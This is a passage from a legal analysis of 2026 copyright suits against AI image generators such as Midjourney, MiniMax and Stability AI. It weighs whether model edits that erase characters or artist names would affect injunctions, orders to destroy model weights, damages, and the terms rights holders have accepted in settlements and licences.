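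The same studios are suing MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo service generates images and videos. Another defendant, Nanonoble, has also relied on *Cox*. AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026) reports that Nanonoble denied encouraging infringement or tailoring its service to it, in a round of motions due in April 2026. In their complaint, the studios object to advertising that called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". An edit could stop Hailuo from drawing the studios' characters in future, but a court could still treat the advertising as encouragement for the pictures users have already made.

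### The artists' suit and its timetable

Sarah Andersen and other artists sued in January 2023, more than two years before the studios did. Their case continues against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that all four companies face copyright claims and that only Midjourney faces Lanham Act claims.

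Opening expert reports are due next, on 8 December 2026. Responses are due on 25 January 2027 and replies on 11 March. Both sides must file their main motions by 17 June. On 29 September 2027, Judge William Orrick, who let the artists' claims proceed in 2024, will hear those motions, which concern whether the artists can represent a larger class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has set no trial date, and he wrote of the timetable, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." A company that wants its experts to describe an edit therefore has only a few months to make and test one.

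An edit would help Stability AI less than it would help Midjourney. People have already downloaded Stable Diffusion's weights and could keep using them even if Stability AI published an edited version. If the artists prove that the original weights contain copies of their pictures, the company would still be liable for having distributed those weights. DeviantArt and Runway could edit the models they offer, but they would face the same problem with any weights they had already released.

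Erasing the artists' names would also be a poor answer to their copyright claims, which depend on particular pictures, not styles. A model that no longer responded to Kelly McKernan's name might still reproduce a memorised painting when given another prompt. To answer those claims, the companies would need to identify the pictures their models reproduce and show that people can no longer recover them.

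An edit aimed at names is more relevant to the Lanham Act claims. The artists object that Midjourney's chief executive shared a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles the service could supposedly imitate, and they say this implied their endorsement. They also claim trade dress in the distinctive look of their work. If the model no longer responded to the artists' names, Midjourney would have less reason to promote those names, and users would find it harder to imitate the artists' work. But the company would still have published the list, and users could still describe an artist's look in other words.

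The number of artists is a more serious obstacle. The list has 4,700 names, far more than the 500 whose erasure with UCE ruined Stable Diffusion. If Orrick lets the artists represent a large class, an edit that protects only those who brought the case would leave out most of the people with claims. Midjourney could instead block every name on the list with a simple prompt filter, which would cost much less and wouldn't damage the model.

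### Whether an edit makes an injunction unnecessary

A claimant who wins a US copyright case does not automatically get an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case from 2006, the Supreme Court required a claimant to show four things, and courts now apply the same test to copyright:

- The claimant has suffered irreparable harm.
- Money and other legal remedies cannot adequately compensate for it.
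- An injunction is fair when the court compares the hardship to each side.
- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

An effective edit weakens the claimant's case on the first two points. If subscribers can no longer generate Spider-Man, Marvel has less future harm to prevent, and money may be enough to compensate for past harm. Judge Lee reasoned similarly about the guardrails in *Concord v. Anthropic*. Marvel would answer that the edit still fails for some prompts, and that it has lost control over who may use the character, a harm that is hard to measure in money.

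The balance of hardships may favour an injunction once the developer has made the edit. Midjourney would have little basis for objecting to an order to keep an edit that it had chosen to make and that left its service working well. An order to train a new model without any of the studios' works would be a much greater burden. The developer could argue that a broad order would harm the public interest by preventing parodies and other lawful pictures, although its own edit would prevent many of them too.

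Courts are also wary of defendants who stop voluntarily, because they could start again after the case ends. A defendant who argues that its change has made a claim moot must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. Warner Bros. Discovery's account of the lifted video block would make this harder for Midjourney to show. An edit to a hosted model is almost as easy to reverse as a filter, since the company can switch back to the original weights, which it has to keep as evidence. Midjourney would have a better chance of avoiding a contested injunction if it agreed to a binding order, as Anthropic did with the music publishers.

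Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing. An order requiring "appropriate copyright protection measures" would probably be too vague, because Midjourney could not tell whether an edit that fails once in 1,000 requests was appropriate. A better order would use a test like the one proposed earlier, with an agreed list of characters and a numerical tolerance for failures. It should not specify an editing method, since the method might fail or become outdated.

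### Whether a court could order the model destroyed

Under Section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a judge may order the destruction or "other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies at the end of a case. The order may also cover moulds, masters, film negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce such copies. Rights holders could argue that a model's weights are infringing copies because they contain memorised works. Even if the weights are not copies, rights holders could argue that they resemble a master recording because people can use them to make infringing pictures.

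An edit affects these two arguments differently. If the weights are infringing copies because they contain a memorised film still, the developer has to show that the edit removed it. If the model is only a tool for making infringing pictures, the developer could argue that the edited version no longer makes them. Suppression might then be enough, though Marvel could reply that a little further training would restore the model's ability to make them.

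The phrase "other reasonable disposition" allows a judge to accept an edit instead of destruction, and the word "may" leaves the choice to the judge. A judge would probably hesitate to destroy a large model over a small share of what it can do, particularly if an edit dealt with most of the infringement. Destruction would be more likely if the developer had used pirated training data or breached an earlier injunction. If the weights have been published, either remedy would reach only the copies controlled by the defendant and others bound by the order.

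### Damages for the pictures already made

Editing a model cannot undo past copying, for which a copyright owner may claim its actual losses plus the infringer's profits. The owner may instead choose statutory damages, which normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100 works, that is $75,000 to $3 million, or up to $15 million for wilful infringement. Disney and Universal say Midjourney's revenue in 2024 was $300 million.

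The law sets statutory damages per work rather than per picture, so a developer whose model generated Spider-Man a million times faces the same range for each work as one whose model generated him once. An edit that cuts the number of infringing pictures by 99% therefore does not reduce the number of awards, although a jury might choose a lower figure within the range. The edit has a more direct effect if the copyright owner claims its own losses and the developer's profits, because both should stop growing once the pictures stop. Artists generally cannot claim statutory damages for infringement that began before they registered their work, and many never register.

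Whether infringement was wilful depends mainly on what the developer knew and did at the time. Midjourney admitted that it had received letters from Disney and Universal and had not responded to their substance before the studios sued. An edit made in December 2026 would not change that. It could help show that any later infringement was not wilful, though Marvel would ask why the company had not made the edit two years earlier.

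A rule of evidence limits how far Marvel could use an edit against Midjourney. US courts generally do not let a claimant use a later improvement to prove that the defendant was at fault before making it, because that would discourage people from fixing problems. However, if Midjourney claimed that an edit was impossible, or that it had no control over its outputs, the studios could use the edit to prove otherwise. Lawyers mostly use the rule in cases about accidents and defective products, so they may dispute whether it applies to copyright claims. Even so, the rule should reassure developers that making an edit does not amount to admitting fault.

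The studios also do not need the edit to prove that Midjourney could have acted sooner. They can rely on the filters it already used for nudity and violence, and on published methods such as ESD, which date from 2023. Delaying an edit until the case ends would do little to protect such a developer from the accusation and would allow more infringing pictures in the meantime.

### What rights holders have accepted by agreement

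Settlements and licences offer some evidence of what rights holders want when they can negotiate the terms. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay the authors and destroy the pirated book files, but it did not have to retrain or edit any model. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct and kept any claims about infringing outputs, which were not at issue in the case.

Music companies have asked for more in two settlements, which made a different model the lasting solution and controls on outputs a temporary or additional measure. When Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025, the companies announced that Suno would introduce licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Universal Music's settlement with Udio, another song generator, provided for a new service trained on licensed music. Until that service launched, Udio would keep users' songs inside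 its platform and add filtering and fingerprinting, which identifies recordings automatically.

Disney has also been willing to license its characters to an AI company for payment. In December 2025 it agreed to let OpenAI use more than 200 of them in the video generator Sora. The deal excluded actors' faces and voices and committed OpenAI to controls on outputs. OpenAI announced Sora's closure the following March, so the arrangement had little time to work. A developer that had permanently erased those characters from its model would have to restore them to use such a licence. Filters suit this kind of agreement better, because the developer can allow a character for one customer, block it for another and change the list when the licence ends.

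The announced terms of these agreements do not rely on editing a model to remove what it learned from a work. The agreements also complicate rights holders' requests for injunctions. If Disney will license Darth Vader to one company for money, Midjourney can argue that money would also compensate Disney for unlicensed images of him. Disney's best reply is that it chose the company, the characters and the controls when it granted the license, and that Midjourney gave it no such choice.
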